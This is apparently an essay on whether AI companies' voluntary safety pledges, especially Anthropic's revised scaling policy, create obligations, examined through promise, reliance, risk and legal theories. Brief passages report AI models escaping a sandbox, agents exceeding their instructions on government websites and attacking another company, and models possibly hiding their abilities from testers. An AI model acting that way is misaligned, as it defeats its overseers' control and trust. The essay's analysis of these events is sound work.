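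Principle D requires people to take care not to give others "reasonable but false expectations" of their future conduct when they have good reason to believe the others would lose a lot by relying on those expectations. A company can breach this principle without lying. If its managers sincerely want eight weeks of testing but haven't checked whether the launch date allows it, they have been careless with the hospital from the day of the announcement.

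Principle L, on loss prevention, applies afterwards. If someone has deliberately or carelessly led another person to expect something, and has good reason to think that person will suffer a significant loss if it doesn't happen, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. The company can choose the steps. It could warn the hospital in week two, in time for it to run its own tests, pay for the harm the hospital suffers, or give the testers their eight weeks after all. Principle F would normally allow only the last.

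This makes the view more lenient than the promise view when a warning is useful, but it can be almost as strict when a warning comes too late. An engineer who turned down another job in 2023 because of a company's pledge can't get those years back when the company tells her in 2026 that it has changed its mind.

Philosophers usually count the leniency as a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that duties of care can't explain why an honest and careful person whose circumstances change still may not simply back out of a promise. Scanlon adds Principle F partly to deal with this. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elinor Mason argues that a promise is just one way of inducing trust, and that breaking it does the same harm as misleading someone by other means. If she is right, a company that meant what it said, later found good reason to stop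 at three weeks and warned everyone in time has nothing left to answer for.

A more serious objection is that people often rely on things they have no right to rely on. The people of Königsberg are said to have set their clocks by Kant's afternoon walk, but Kant would not have wronged them by staying in. The legal theorist Stephen Smith argues that reliance creates an obligation only when the person was entitled to rely, and that only a theory of promising that doesn't depend on harm can explain that entitlement. Principle D partly answers this objection because it covers only reasonable expectations that someone has led others to form, and Kant did nothing to make anyone expect his walk. A company that publishes a figure to reassure people has done something to create an expectation, but Smith could still ask why reassurance short of a promise should entitle anyone to performance. A defender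 of the reliance view can reply that such reassurance entitles people only to care and a timely warning.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

Anthropic stated in its policy from the start that the board could revise it. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains why such a caveat might seem to prevent an obligation from arising. Scanlon thinks a speaker can avoid an obligation by adding something like "but I may change my mind". Because this is so easy, he sees no unfairness in holding people to the assurances they choose to give without it.

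But a speaker who disclaims any promise also makes the stated intention less believable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) points out. A hospital that read "eight weeks, but we may change our minds" would probably run its own tests. The company therefore has to choose between being believed and being free to change course. Critics of Anthropic say it tried to have both by putting the reservation in the text and letting its staff speak as though the reservation hardly mattered.

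Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that a disclaimer can't cancel obligations that a company's conduct has created. He writes about AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. In February 2023 the company behind one of them, Replika, removed sexual roleplay, and users found their companions "cold" and "distant". Lange compares such companies to a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and hears about her fears and her family. The adviser can't escape the resulting obligations by saying "I never formally promised anything" or by pointing to a contract that denies any special duty. If the adviser was following a script that the firm wrote to build trust, the firm is responsible too, because it designed the method, knew it would work and gained from it. Lange thinks a firm that profits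 from expectations it can't honour has a weaker claim that other considerations outweigh the wrong.

Parts of this apply to safety pledges. If Anthropic knew that people were counting on its pledge and benefited from it, the lack of a formal promise is not a complete defence. Lange also holds that a duty of this kind remains even when something outweighs it, which fits the idea of moral residue.

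His main argument doesn't carry over, though. It concerns products that invite the trust people place in a friend, and he contrasts them with office software, whose users are disappointed when it fails but not wronged. Few people trust a safety policy as they trust a friend. He also thinks disclosure fails because companion apps are designed to keep users from thinking about the small print while they chat. But most readers of Anthropic's policy were professionals studying a document that contained the revision clause. His reasoning applies better to what employees said in person, where listeners had only the speaker's word to go on.

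Courts have sometimes given disclaimers more weight than Lange does. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after a bank vouched for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords accepted that a bank could be liable to someone who relied on its careless statement, but held that this bank was protected because it had given its reference "without responsibility".

### What Anthropic's staff told people

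Habryka's report that employees described the RSP as a mast is the most direct evidence that Anthropic raised expectations. He believed Anthropic had already broken an earlier understanding about not advancing AI capabilities, and he was questioning its employees about it. He recalls that in almost every conversation they told him that the RSP, unlike any vague earlier assurances, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. If his account is accurate, they were asking a sceptic to rely on the policy.

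In the 2023 exchange over when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger told the critic that it was hard to take anything else they said seriously, and called such objections "exceedingly lazy takes". Whether he wronged readers depends, on this view, on what a reasonable reader would have concluded from the reply and whether he should have foreseen it, rather than on whether Anthropic had bound itself, which was the important point on the promise view. Even if he was only describing the policy's text, as he now says, a reader in 2023 could easily have concluded that only someone who hadn't read it would doubt that Anthropic would pause. He could have prevented this by adding that the board was free to change the conditions.

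Zvi asks whether employees who talked this way had a false impression themselves. Habryka would be surprised if they now said anyone had deceived them, because they were senior and had helped draft the policy. Principle D covers honest mistakes, so even if the staff were overconfident in good faith, Anthropic could still have been careless in letting them speak for it.

The evidence is mixed. Thomas recalls being open for some time about his view that a unilateral pause was fairly unlikely, and Habryka accepts that Karnofsky never gave him the stronger impression. Someone who had talked to Thomas or Karnofsky had less reason to count on a pause than someone who had talked only to Habryka's other contacts.

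### What Anthropic gained

Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that Anthropic and its staff presented the commitments as firmer than they were, and lists four ways they used that impression. Thomas responded to all four.

| What Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks they used the commitments for | Thomas's answer |
|---|---|
| Dismissing and undermining critics | He expects that this happened, but thinks the Hubinger exchange is a bad example |
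| Recruiting people worried about safety | The RSP "definitely played some role", though talk of not pushing the frontier mattered much more |
| Arguing for voluntary commitments when governments had more appetite for strict rules | The aim was to make such rules more likely, by showing that the commitments worked |
| Attracting safety-conscious investors, which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls plausible but unconfirmed | He won't comment on fundraising, but notes that an early round, the Series A, came well before the RSP |

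The answer on recruitment is the most telling, because Thomas works at Anthropic and says he regrets whatever part he played in it. Habryka adds that the employees themselves gained, because the policy made it socially acceptable among people worried about AI to work at Anthropic, and those employees are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

A company can gain from a pledge without wronging anyone, as a shop gains from an honest guarantee. The gains matter because they make it harder for Anthropic to say that it couldn't have known people were taking the pledge seriously. If the RSP helped it hire people who worried about safety, its recruiters must have had some idea that the pledge mattered to them.

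### Who lost by relying

Karnofsky says he has seen few specifics about who made plans around the pledge. He guesses that there is some truth in claims that people did, but he can't recall coming across a case himself. This does little to weaken the promise view, but it bears directly on the complaint under the reliance view, because Principles D and L both concern significant losses.

Employees who joined because of the pledge are the most likely to have lost something, though most of them won't have lost money. An engineer could complain that she spent two years building systems she would have refused to build had she known that the company might drop its pledge to pause. That seems a significant loss, even if her shares have made her rich. But aysja says that people based career decisions on the pledge without naming any of them, and Thomas concedes that the policy helped with hiring,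 which doesn't show that any particular person would otherwise have gone elsewhere. People rarely write down why they took a job, so the shortage of examples is weak evidence that there were none. Still, it leaves the case against Anthropic resting on general impressions rather than on records such as dated emails.

Other people may have relied on the pledge by not pushing for a slowdown. Zvi writes that many who feared AI saw the RSP as a compromise, under which Anthropic could carry on for now because it would have to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Habryka describes a dispute from around 2023 over whether to press governments for an immediate slowdown or to work on tests and conditional commitments. He estimates that about 60 per cent of the talent and money in the field went into tests and commitments. If those people would otherwise have campaigned for a slowdown, they gave up a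 lot.

Others in the same discussion think Habryka overstates the share, and Karnofsky says he saw almost no political appetite for slowing AI down immediately. If he is right, campaigners who held back lost little, because they would have failed anyway. The strategy they relied on also involved several companies, governments and testing organisations, so Anthropic could be responsible for only part of their disappointment.

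If some of these losses are real, a warning in February 2026 came too late to prevent them, though it did help anyone who had yet to decide where to work. Anthropic could still offer the others something like compensation. It could let employees who joined because of the pledge leave without losing their unvested shares. It could also offer public support for the law to campaigners and officials who accepted a voluntary pledge in its place.

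### The earlier impression about the frontier

Before Anthropic published the RSP, many people believed that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities by releasing models more capable than anyone else's. Ruben Bloom, whom Zvi quotes, says employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic "commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less about the company. Zvi had the same impression. By April 2026, he considered Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, clearly at the frontier, and he had heard the reply that Anthropic never promised not to push it.

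That reply may be true. Zvi himself allows that Anthropic may never have strictly promised, and that the message may have changed as people passed it on. Habryka says most of the evidence is private, so outsiders can't easily judge it, whereas the RSP left a public record. The promise view is hard to apply here because nobody can point to the words of the promise. The reliance view fits better, because Zvi's complaint is that Anthropic must have known what people believed, and knew they were making major life decisions based on it, but didn't correct them.

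A company can't correct every rumour about itself, but it has a stronger duty to correct one that its own employees started. Thomas said that talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more than the RSP in recruiting, which suggests that employees at least repeated the rumour. No public document shows what the company's leaders authorised or knew.

The episode also affects how people should judge the RSP. By 2023 Anthropic had good reason to know that listeners took its staff at their word, so it should have been more careful about what they said. But anyone who had felt misled about the frontier had been warned, and Anthropic could fairly say that it was less reasonable for them to rely just as heavily on the next assurance. Habryka seems to have recognised the risk, since he kept asking whether the new commitment was firmer than the old one. Given the answers he reports, it would be hard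 for Anthropic to blame him for believing them.

### Promissory estoppel

US courts can sometimes enforce a promise for which the promisor received nothing in exchange, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The promisor must have had reason to expect that someone would act on the promise, someone must have done so, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. According to the official comment in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, the last condition may depend on how reasonable, definite and substantial the reliance was, and on how formally the promisor spoke.

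In a 1959 case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a firm's board offered a long-serving employee a pension whenever she chose to retire. She kept working for a time and then retired, but a new management refused to pay. The court made the firm pay, even though the new managers had not made the promise themselves. Similarly, Anthropic could hardly free itself from its commitment by pointing out that Karnofsky joined after 2023.

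Assurances from a company's staff can also make it liable to those who relied on them. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a baker sold his business and moved house after a supermarket chain's representatives assured him that $18,000 would get him a franchise. The price then kept rising. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the chain liable, although the parties had never agreed on a contract. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this case as exceptional and says courts read the doctrine, promissory estoppel, narrowly and seldom use it.

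The best claim of this kind would come from an engineer who left a good job after a recruiter assured her that the company would pause. She would still have to show that the recruiter made a promise, and the revision clause would count against her. No court appears to have enforced an AI safety pledge on this ground. Elon Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in February 2024, included a promissory estoppel claim, but that claim concerned the company's founding commitments, and he withdrew the suit that June before the court ruled on it.

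### Liability for a voluntary undertaking

People who take on a protective task they had no duty to perform can be liable if they do it carelessly. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the owners of a barge that ran aground blamed a lighthouse whose light had gone out. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had no duty to provide the lighthouse, but that once it had led sailors to depend on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working and, if the light failed, to repair it or warn sailors. These are close to the options Principle L allows.

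The victim must generally show that the defendant took on a service needed for someone's safety and performed it without reasonable care, and that this caused physical harm, either by increasing the danger or because someone had relied on the service. The person who relied need not be the person harmed. If the hospital skipped its own tests because of the pledge and the faulty model injured a patient, the patient might have a claim even without having heard of the company.

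Courts disagree about whether an announcement counts as an undertaking if the speaker never begins the task. The company in the eight-week case did begin, so a patient could argue that it had started a protective service and abandoned it without telling anyone. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge has not led to any known injury, so nobody could bring such a claim over it now. No court appears to have applied this rule to an AI company's safety pledge.

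### Deceptive claims

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company for a deceptive claim. Under the policy it has followed since 1983, it has to show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular customer lost money, so a regulator could succeed where critics relying on Scanlon's principles would lack evidence.

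The FTC has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The firm had told customers that it would not rent out their personal information, and then did so. It later rewrote its policy to permit this and applied the new version to data it already held. The FTC objected to the broken assurance, the retroactive change and the firm's failure to tell customers about the change properly, and Gateway settled. The case is very close to Habryka's example of the website that changes its rules on private messages, and it suggests that a company with the right to revise a policy must still tell its customers when it does.

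In 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to make more use of customers' data could be deceptive, and it acted against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "robot lawyer" could do. It doesn't appear to have brought a case over a dropped safety pledge, though some newer state laws directly cover false statements about AI safety. The FTC's rule against deception protects customers, so an investor, or a researcher who took a job because of a pledge, would have to rely on other laws.

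The FTC could easily pursue the company in the eight-week case, because it left a specific, false claim about its product public. Anthropic is in a better position over the pause pledge, which it withdrew openly. Its March 2025 web summary, which did not mention the withdrawn ASL-4 promise, is closer to what the FTC objected to in Gateway's case. But the FTC would have to show that the omission was likely to affect customers' decisions, and few people choosing a chatbot had heard of ASL-4.

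## The view that the safety measures were owed without any pledge

Suppose the model in the eight-week case might help a novice make a weapon. On this view, the company's main fault is that it released a dangerous model without testing it properly. A rival that released an equally dangerous model after three weeks, without ever having made a pledge, would share that fault. The company's pledge only acknowledged a duty it already had.

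A safety measure can be morally required even if no law requires it. In a town with no hygiene code, a restaurant owner still mustn't serve chicken that smells off. A sign saying that the kitchen throws out bad meat may reassure customers, but serving the chicken would be wrong without the sign. Someone who holds this view must show that releasing the model without the measure exposes people to a risk they shouldn't have to bear, but needn't show that anyone made a promise or relied on one.

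### When a risk wrongs someone

Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian. The pedestrian is unhurt and never notices the driver, yet on several plausible accounts she has wronged him. So a company can't show that it wronged no one just by pointing out that no one was hurt.

But if every risk wronged someone, even driving to work would wrong people. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate a person's rights. One answer is to set a threshold, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nozick's objection that a tradition which condemns stealing even a pin sets no minimum for harms that are certain, so it has no obvious way to set one for harms that are unlikely. Another answer is to allow risky activities as long as those who cause harm compensate the people they harm.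 Endörfer gives compensation a large role where an activity is highly beneficial and banning it would be very burdensome. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both answers and concludes that a right against being put at risk looks untenable unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

Compensation is least useful for the most serious AI risks, since no company could make up for thousands of deaths. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it can be wrong to impose a risk of harm that no one could realistically repair. Such a principle must still allow driving, even though driving also kills people.

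Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and that this right is overridden only when the exposure is part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to their advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but all of them get to drive. The word "equitable" rules out a society in which one class does all the dangerous jobs and gets very little in return. Hansson rejects the rule that total benefits must exceed total risks, because it would let a factory endanger its neighbours whenever the rest of the country gained enough. He also rejects requiring each risk to benefit each person exposed to it, because that would end car traffic.

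Under Hansson's rule, the company has to justify exposing a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith, to risk, and showing that its model does more good than harm overall isn't enough. She may well gain from AI, but the company has to explain why she should bear the extra risk from five missing weeks of tests. If it released early to close a security hole in her hospital's software, she has probably gained from that too, but if it wanted five more weeks of sales, most of the gain goes to the company.

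The person exposed to the risk also had no say in it. Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish the people who decide on a risk from those who benefit from it and those exposed to it, and use the idea of domination for cases where a decision harms people who had no part in it. The company can't ask everyone on Earth for consent, and no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. But when a legislature has not considered a risk, a company can't claim that the public has accepted it.

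### How much risk is too much

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. A new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but Häggström thinks its developer has even more reason for restraint, because the lives of billions of people may be at stake and nobody has asked their permission.

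He is less sure where to draw the line. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average, but philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release, because at 2 per cent a time humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases.

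The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that, even with cost-effective precautions, five of 24 risks would have more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years. That would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. The experts held AI developers and governance actors such as regulators most responsible for addressing the risks. However, a loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, and the five risks included unemployment and environmental harm, which outside testers can do little about. The survey supports a general duty to take precautions better than it supports any one measure. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), nobody has yet settled how to define acceptable risk for the most advanced models.

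A company can owe precautions before anyone has proved that the danger is real. Hansson describes checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he will reasonably refuse, because the higher stakes call for more certainty. He thinks decision-makers shouldn't ignore early signs of danger merely because those signs fall short of scientific proof.

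The uncertainty of Karnofsky's "grey zone" is therefore a good reason for precautions such as Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. It is a weaker reason for a pause, which is much more burdensome and so needs better evidence.

### Reasonable care

Negligence law also requires precautions that no statute names. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a US court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of due care, although tugs commonly went without one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost for lack of one.

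*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a common, though disputed, formula for this comparison. Skipping a precaution is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm, L its size and B the burden of preventing it. Suppose five more weeks of tests would cost the company $20 million and cut the probability of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. The tests would then be worth $100 million, so skipping them would be negligent. For a slightly faster version of a safe model, the tests might cut the probability by only 0.001 percentage points. They would then be worth $100,000, so the company could skip them. The formula ignores who bears the risk and who saves the money, which is the fault Hansson found in comparing totals.

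Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already help to define reasonable care. One such standard, a US government framework, suggests that developers have a plan to halt any system that poses an unacceptable risk. In their view, a company without such a plan has breached its duty of care and would be liable for any resulting harm. That inference may be hasty, because the framework's publisher says developers may apply it as suits their needs. But if they are right, a company that has never pledged anything needs such a plan as much as Anthropic does.

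*Operational Agency* (2026) extends the tugboat case to a company's own records, arguing that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them. On this view, if testers find something worrying in week three, the company can't treat the remaining weeks of testing as optional.

The legal parallel is limited because courts usually require an injury before they award damages for negligence. Adam would have no grounds to sue, even if Beth wronged him.

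### The company's own words as evidence

When Anthropic committed in 2024 to safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", it implied that the risks would be unacceptable without them. Whether or not the commitment was a promise, it is evidence of what the company thought safety required. Similarly, if a landlord writes that a flat's wiring must be replaced before anyone can safely live there, his tenants have reason to think the flat is unsafe, even if he later withdraws his offer to replace the wiring.

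Around the time of the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, Anthropic advised making such protocols into "product and research requirements", so that missed deadlines would affect a company's ability to keep training models. Version 3.0 no longer commits Anthropic to meeting the strictest standards alone, but it doesn't say they are unnecessary and still recommends them to the whole industry. That recommendation is therefore still the best evidence that the stricter safeguards matter.

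A company's earlier statements about a risk aren't conclusive evidence of it. In 2023 Anthropic admitted that its system involved "building the airplane while flying it", and it later found that it had drawn some of its thresholds badly. A company can rebut its earlier statements by showing that the model is less dangerous than it feared, or that other safeguards work as well, just as a landlord worried about the wiring might call an electrician and learn that it is fine. Complaining about the expense doesn't rebut them. Whether a company can defend itself by saying that a rival would impose the risk anyway is a separate dispute.

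Holding a company's written safety policies against it could also discourage companies from writing them. Many US courts let juries consider a firm's internal safety rules without treating them as the legal standard of care, and that approach seems about right for AI safety commitments. At the least, a company that has published a description of a danger can't claim that it didn't foresee it.

### The denial that anything is beyond duty

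A broader argument is that no act goes beyond duty, so if eight weeks of testing was best, the company had a duty to do it. Luther and Calvin held a similar view of God's demands, which they thought nobody could fully meet, let alone exceed.

*Must We Be Perfect?* defends a secular version, on which the best possible act is always obligatory. If an act is best, the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, and it is hard to see what could make it optional. The paper argues that the main ethical theories do not naturally allow for acts beyond duty, and that nobody can say where to draw the line between required and optional acts. It also suggests that people think they do more than they must because they compare themselves with others, who are no better. This fits companies well, since one that tests for twice as long as its rivals may feel generous when the whole industry tests too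 little.

The paper doesn't conclude that everyone who falls short deserves blame. Ignorance, inability or the extreme difficulty of an act may excuse them.

The usual answer is that "ought" can recommend as well as require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a good outcome doesn't by itself oblige any particular person to bring it about, who must also have some special connection to it. It would be good if someone paid for a stranger's operation, but that doesn't make it a passer-by's duty to pay.

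This answer keeps much charity optional, but it doesn't help the company much, because the company built the model and chose to release it. A defender of the view can therefore accept supererogation, the idea that some good acts go beyond duty, and probably should. Otherwise, even the slightly faster model would need all eight weeks if they did a little more good than harm, which few people would believe.

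### What each measure adds

The duty to pause is strongest when a company has good evidence that it can't keep a dangerous model from thieves or stop it from helping terrorists. In that case, holding the model back is just refraining from endangering people. The company may also have to stop training, since thieves can steal an unreleased model. A pause is much harder to demand when the worry is vague.

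Some form of testing is also a duty, because a company that hasn't looked for a danger can't say that the risk is small. The argument for involving outsiders is that the company has a stake in the result. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who used to work at OpenAI, ranks types of safety evidence from mathematical proof down to "vibes" and places a safety argument that nobody independent has examined just above the bottom.

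However, nothing in the ethics of risk requires exactly eight weeks of testing. Six good weeks might be enough, and Häggström points out that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a model will meet. Some models may also hide their abilities from testers. If the company stops after six adequate weeks, it is still at fault under the promise view but not under this one.

Staged release is one of several ways to limit damage. It matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, because the company can't recall them if a fault appears later. For a model that the company runs on its own computers and can switch off, close monitoring may serve the same purpose.

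The case for publishing a safety report is that Ms. Smith can't judge the company's reasons for exposing her to a risk if she never hears them. Publishing a report doesn't make a model safer by itself, though writing one may reveal problems. Ms. Smith doesn't need every detail, and some details would help attackers. A short public account could be enough if an independent reviewer gets the full report.

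### What withdrawing the pledge changes

Withdrawing a pledge doesn't remove a duty the company had before making it. If the model in the eight-week case needed more than three weeks of testing, neither amending the announcement first nor giving a good explanation of why the pledge had become unworkable would have made the early release permissible. The company has to justify the risk to the people exposed to it.

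The revision clause and the public notice therefore don't settle whether Anthropic acted wrongly, which depends on whether its models are safe enough without the safeguards it no longer commits to. Version 3.0 lowered no safeguard already in place, and METR judged the catastrophic risk from automated research low for the mid-July models, so removing the pledge does not in itself seem to have breached this duty. If Anthropic later releases a model that needs the stricter safeguards and lacks them, it will do wrong on this view, and so will any competitor that does the same, even one that never made a pledge.

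## Whether competition justifies breaking a pledge

A company may accept that it had an obligation and still argue that keeping its pledge would have done more harm than good, because less careful rivals would have pulled ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the 2026 change this way, saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted by Zvi). Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name, reports a similar statement from Anthropic that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and little else.

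The argument has four premises:

1. If a careful company holds back, its rivals will carry on.
2. The careful company will then lose its place among the leaders.
3. With less careful companies in front, the world will be more dangerous than if the careful company had dropped its pledge.
4. A company may break a safety pledge when keeping it would make the world more dangerous.

If all four claims are true, the company may break its pledge. The first three are predictions, so events can count for or against them, but the fourth is a moral claim.

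### Whether rivals would carry on

In February 2026, Anthropic had some reason to think that if it paused, it would do so alone. Other companies had copied its framework, but none had shown much willingness to pause. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the environment would be for policy and coordination.

Six months later a rival, OpenAI, did pause its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026). It paused again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon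 2026). OpenAI says it resumed work on 1 October.

Between the two pauses, the heads of the leading labs called for slower development, all within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published his essay at ten in the morning, and Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

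So other companies do sometimes slow down. But OpenAI stopped because of trouble with its own models, not because a competitor had shown restraint, and each pause was temporary. The September statements did not commit anyone to stopping alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

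Amodei thinks that even if American companies slow down together, giving up more than their lead over Chinese projects would create a serious risk to national security.

The first premise still holds in a weaker form. Rivals probably won't match a long pause by one company, though they may agree to slow down together. If an agreement is possible, a careful company should seek one before it drops its pledge. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation than it was. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Zvi quotes, complained that Anthropic treated political will as something it couldn't influence, while its chief executive kept telling the public that a pause wasn't worth considering.

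The response to Amodei's September essay suggests that McInnis was partly right. However, the same essay might have had no effect in February. It came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Amodei says AI's growing role in building its own successors had also changed his mind.

### What holding back costs

Whether a company loses its place by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Some news reports described a pause in releases, but the passage from Amodei's essay in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, refers to pretraining. Amodei called the delay very substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he evidently thought Anthropic could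 withstand it. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though one day's trading in a newly listed stock proves little.

The delay may also achieve little. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could tell whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs.

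In the eight-week case, the company saved five weeks by releasing early. Anthropic voluntarily gave up more time than that, so the company would struggle to show that finishing the tests would have made it lose its competitive position. Keeping Anthropic's old pledge could have caused a much longer delay, since Karnofsky thought the next level of security would require something close to a pause, and a company with a lead of a few months might lose it in that time.

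Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, uses illustrative numbers to show why it might be bad for the careful company to fall behind. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when that company develops powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance when anyone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

These numbers don't account for how the company's presence affects the race. Suppose staying in gives it a one-in-three chance of finishing first, which lowers the overall risk of things going badly from 40 per cent to about 33. If having one more strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and that adds seven percentage points of risk whoever wins, the benefit disappears. Nobody knows the real figures. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and says that a company that isn't leading can still raise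 the industry's standards, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

It also matters who makes the argument. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about. The leading company has the most to gain from believing that the world needs it to lead. Its rivals may also think of themselves as the careful ones, and if each company drops its safeguards for fear of the others, all of them end up with weaker safeguards than they wanted. Williams and Freund add that a pause might have been a credible signal of danger and prompted governments to act, so a company that considers only its lost market position overlooks a possible benefit of pausing.

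### Whether it matters that others would do it anyway

Kaplan also said that Anthropic shouldn't step aside when others were going ahead and it was "not actually contributing any additional risk". Here he was claiming only that a pause would make no difference, not that it would make things worse.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar choice. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only the results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the fact that George himself would be doing the research, even if someone else would have done it otherwise.

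It seems to matter morally that someone else would take the job if George refused, since George has a reason to accept if he really could slow the research down. But he can't take the job, work as zealously as the other man would have, and then disclaim the results. Similarly, a company that defends staying in the race by saying it is more careful has to remain more careful. Zvi makes the related point that "reality does not grade on a curve", so a model that is no worse than a reckless rival's may still be unsafe.

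A second dangerous model can also add risk. If a rival's model already gives anyone who asks a working recipe for a weapon, another model with the same recipe adds little. But if the danger is that someone steals a model, or that a model escapes its developer's control, each new model adds another chance of that happening. Zvi also notes that the new policy lets Anthropic reach a dangerous threshold first, when no rival is yet imposing the risk. At that point, the claim that others would do it anyway is only a forecast.

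Competition is weakest as a defence against the complaint that the company broke a promise. A rival that never promised to pause doesn't break one by continuing, so the company can't say that a promise would have been broken anyway.

### What a justified breach leaves owed

As it stands, the moral premise would excuse too many broken pledges, because on Ross's view a slight gain doesn't outweigh a promise. Preventing a real chance of thousands of deaths presumably would, but not getting the more careful of two similar chatbots to customers a month sooner.

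Ross thought that even when the gain is large enough to justify breaking a promise, the person who breaks it should feel "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and has a duty to make it up to the promisee somehow.

Judith Jarvis Thomson described the same remainder in terms of rights. To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate a right is to infringe it without adequate justification. In one of her cases, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply is in a locked box on the porch of an owner who is away. You may break open the box and take the drug. Doing so infringes the owner's right but doesn't violate it, and you still owe the owner for the drug and the box.

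Some philosophers think the owner's right never covered such an emergency, so you infringed nothing. They then need another explanation of why you should pay, and they could say that it is unfair for the owner to bear the whole cost of saving the child. That explanation would also support some repair for a dropped pledge, since it would be unfair for the people who relied on the pledge to bear all the losses from a change meant to benefit everybody.

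If Anthropic's pledge was a promise, then a sound argument from competition would make breaking it an infringement rather than a violation, and Anthropic would still have to make amends. It could provide some of the protection the pledge was meant to provide by letting outsiders check its work and by pressing for regulation, which its 2024 escape clause had envisaged. Anthropic now has outside evaluators working inside the company, and Amodei is campaigning for legislation. He doesn't present either as amends for the dropped pledge, though they are close to what amends would require.

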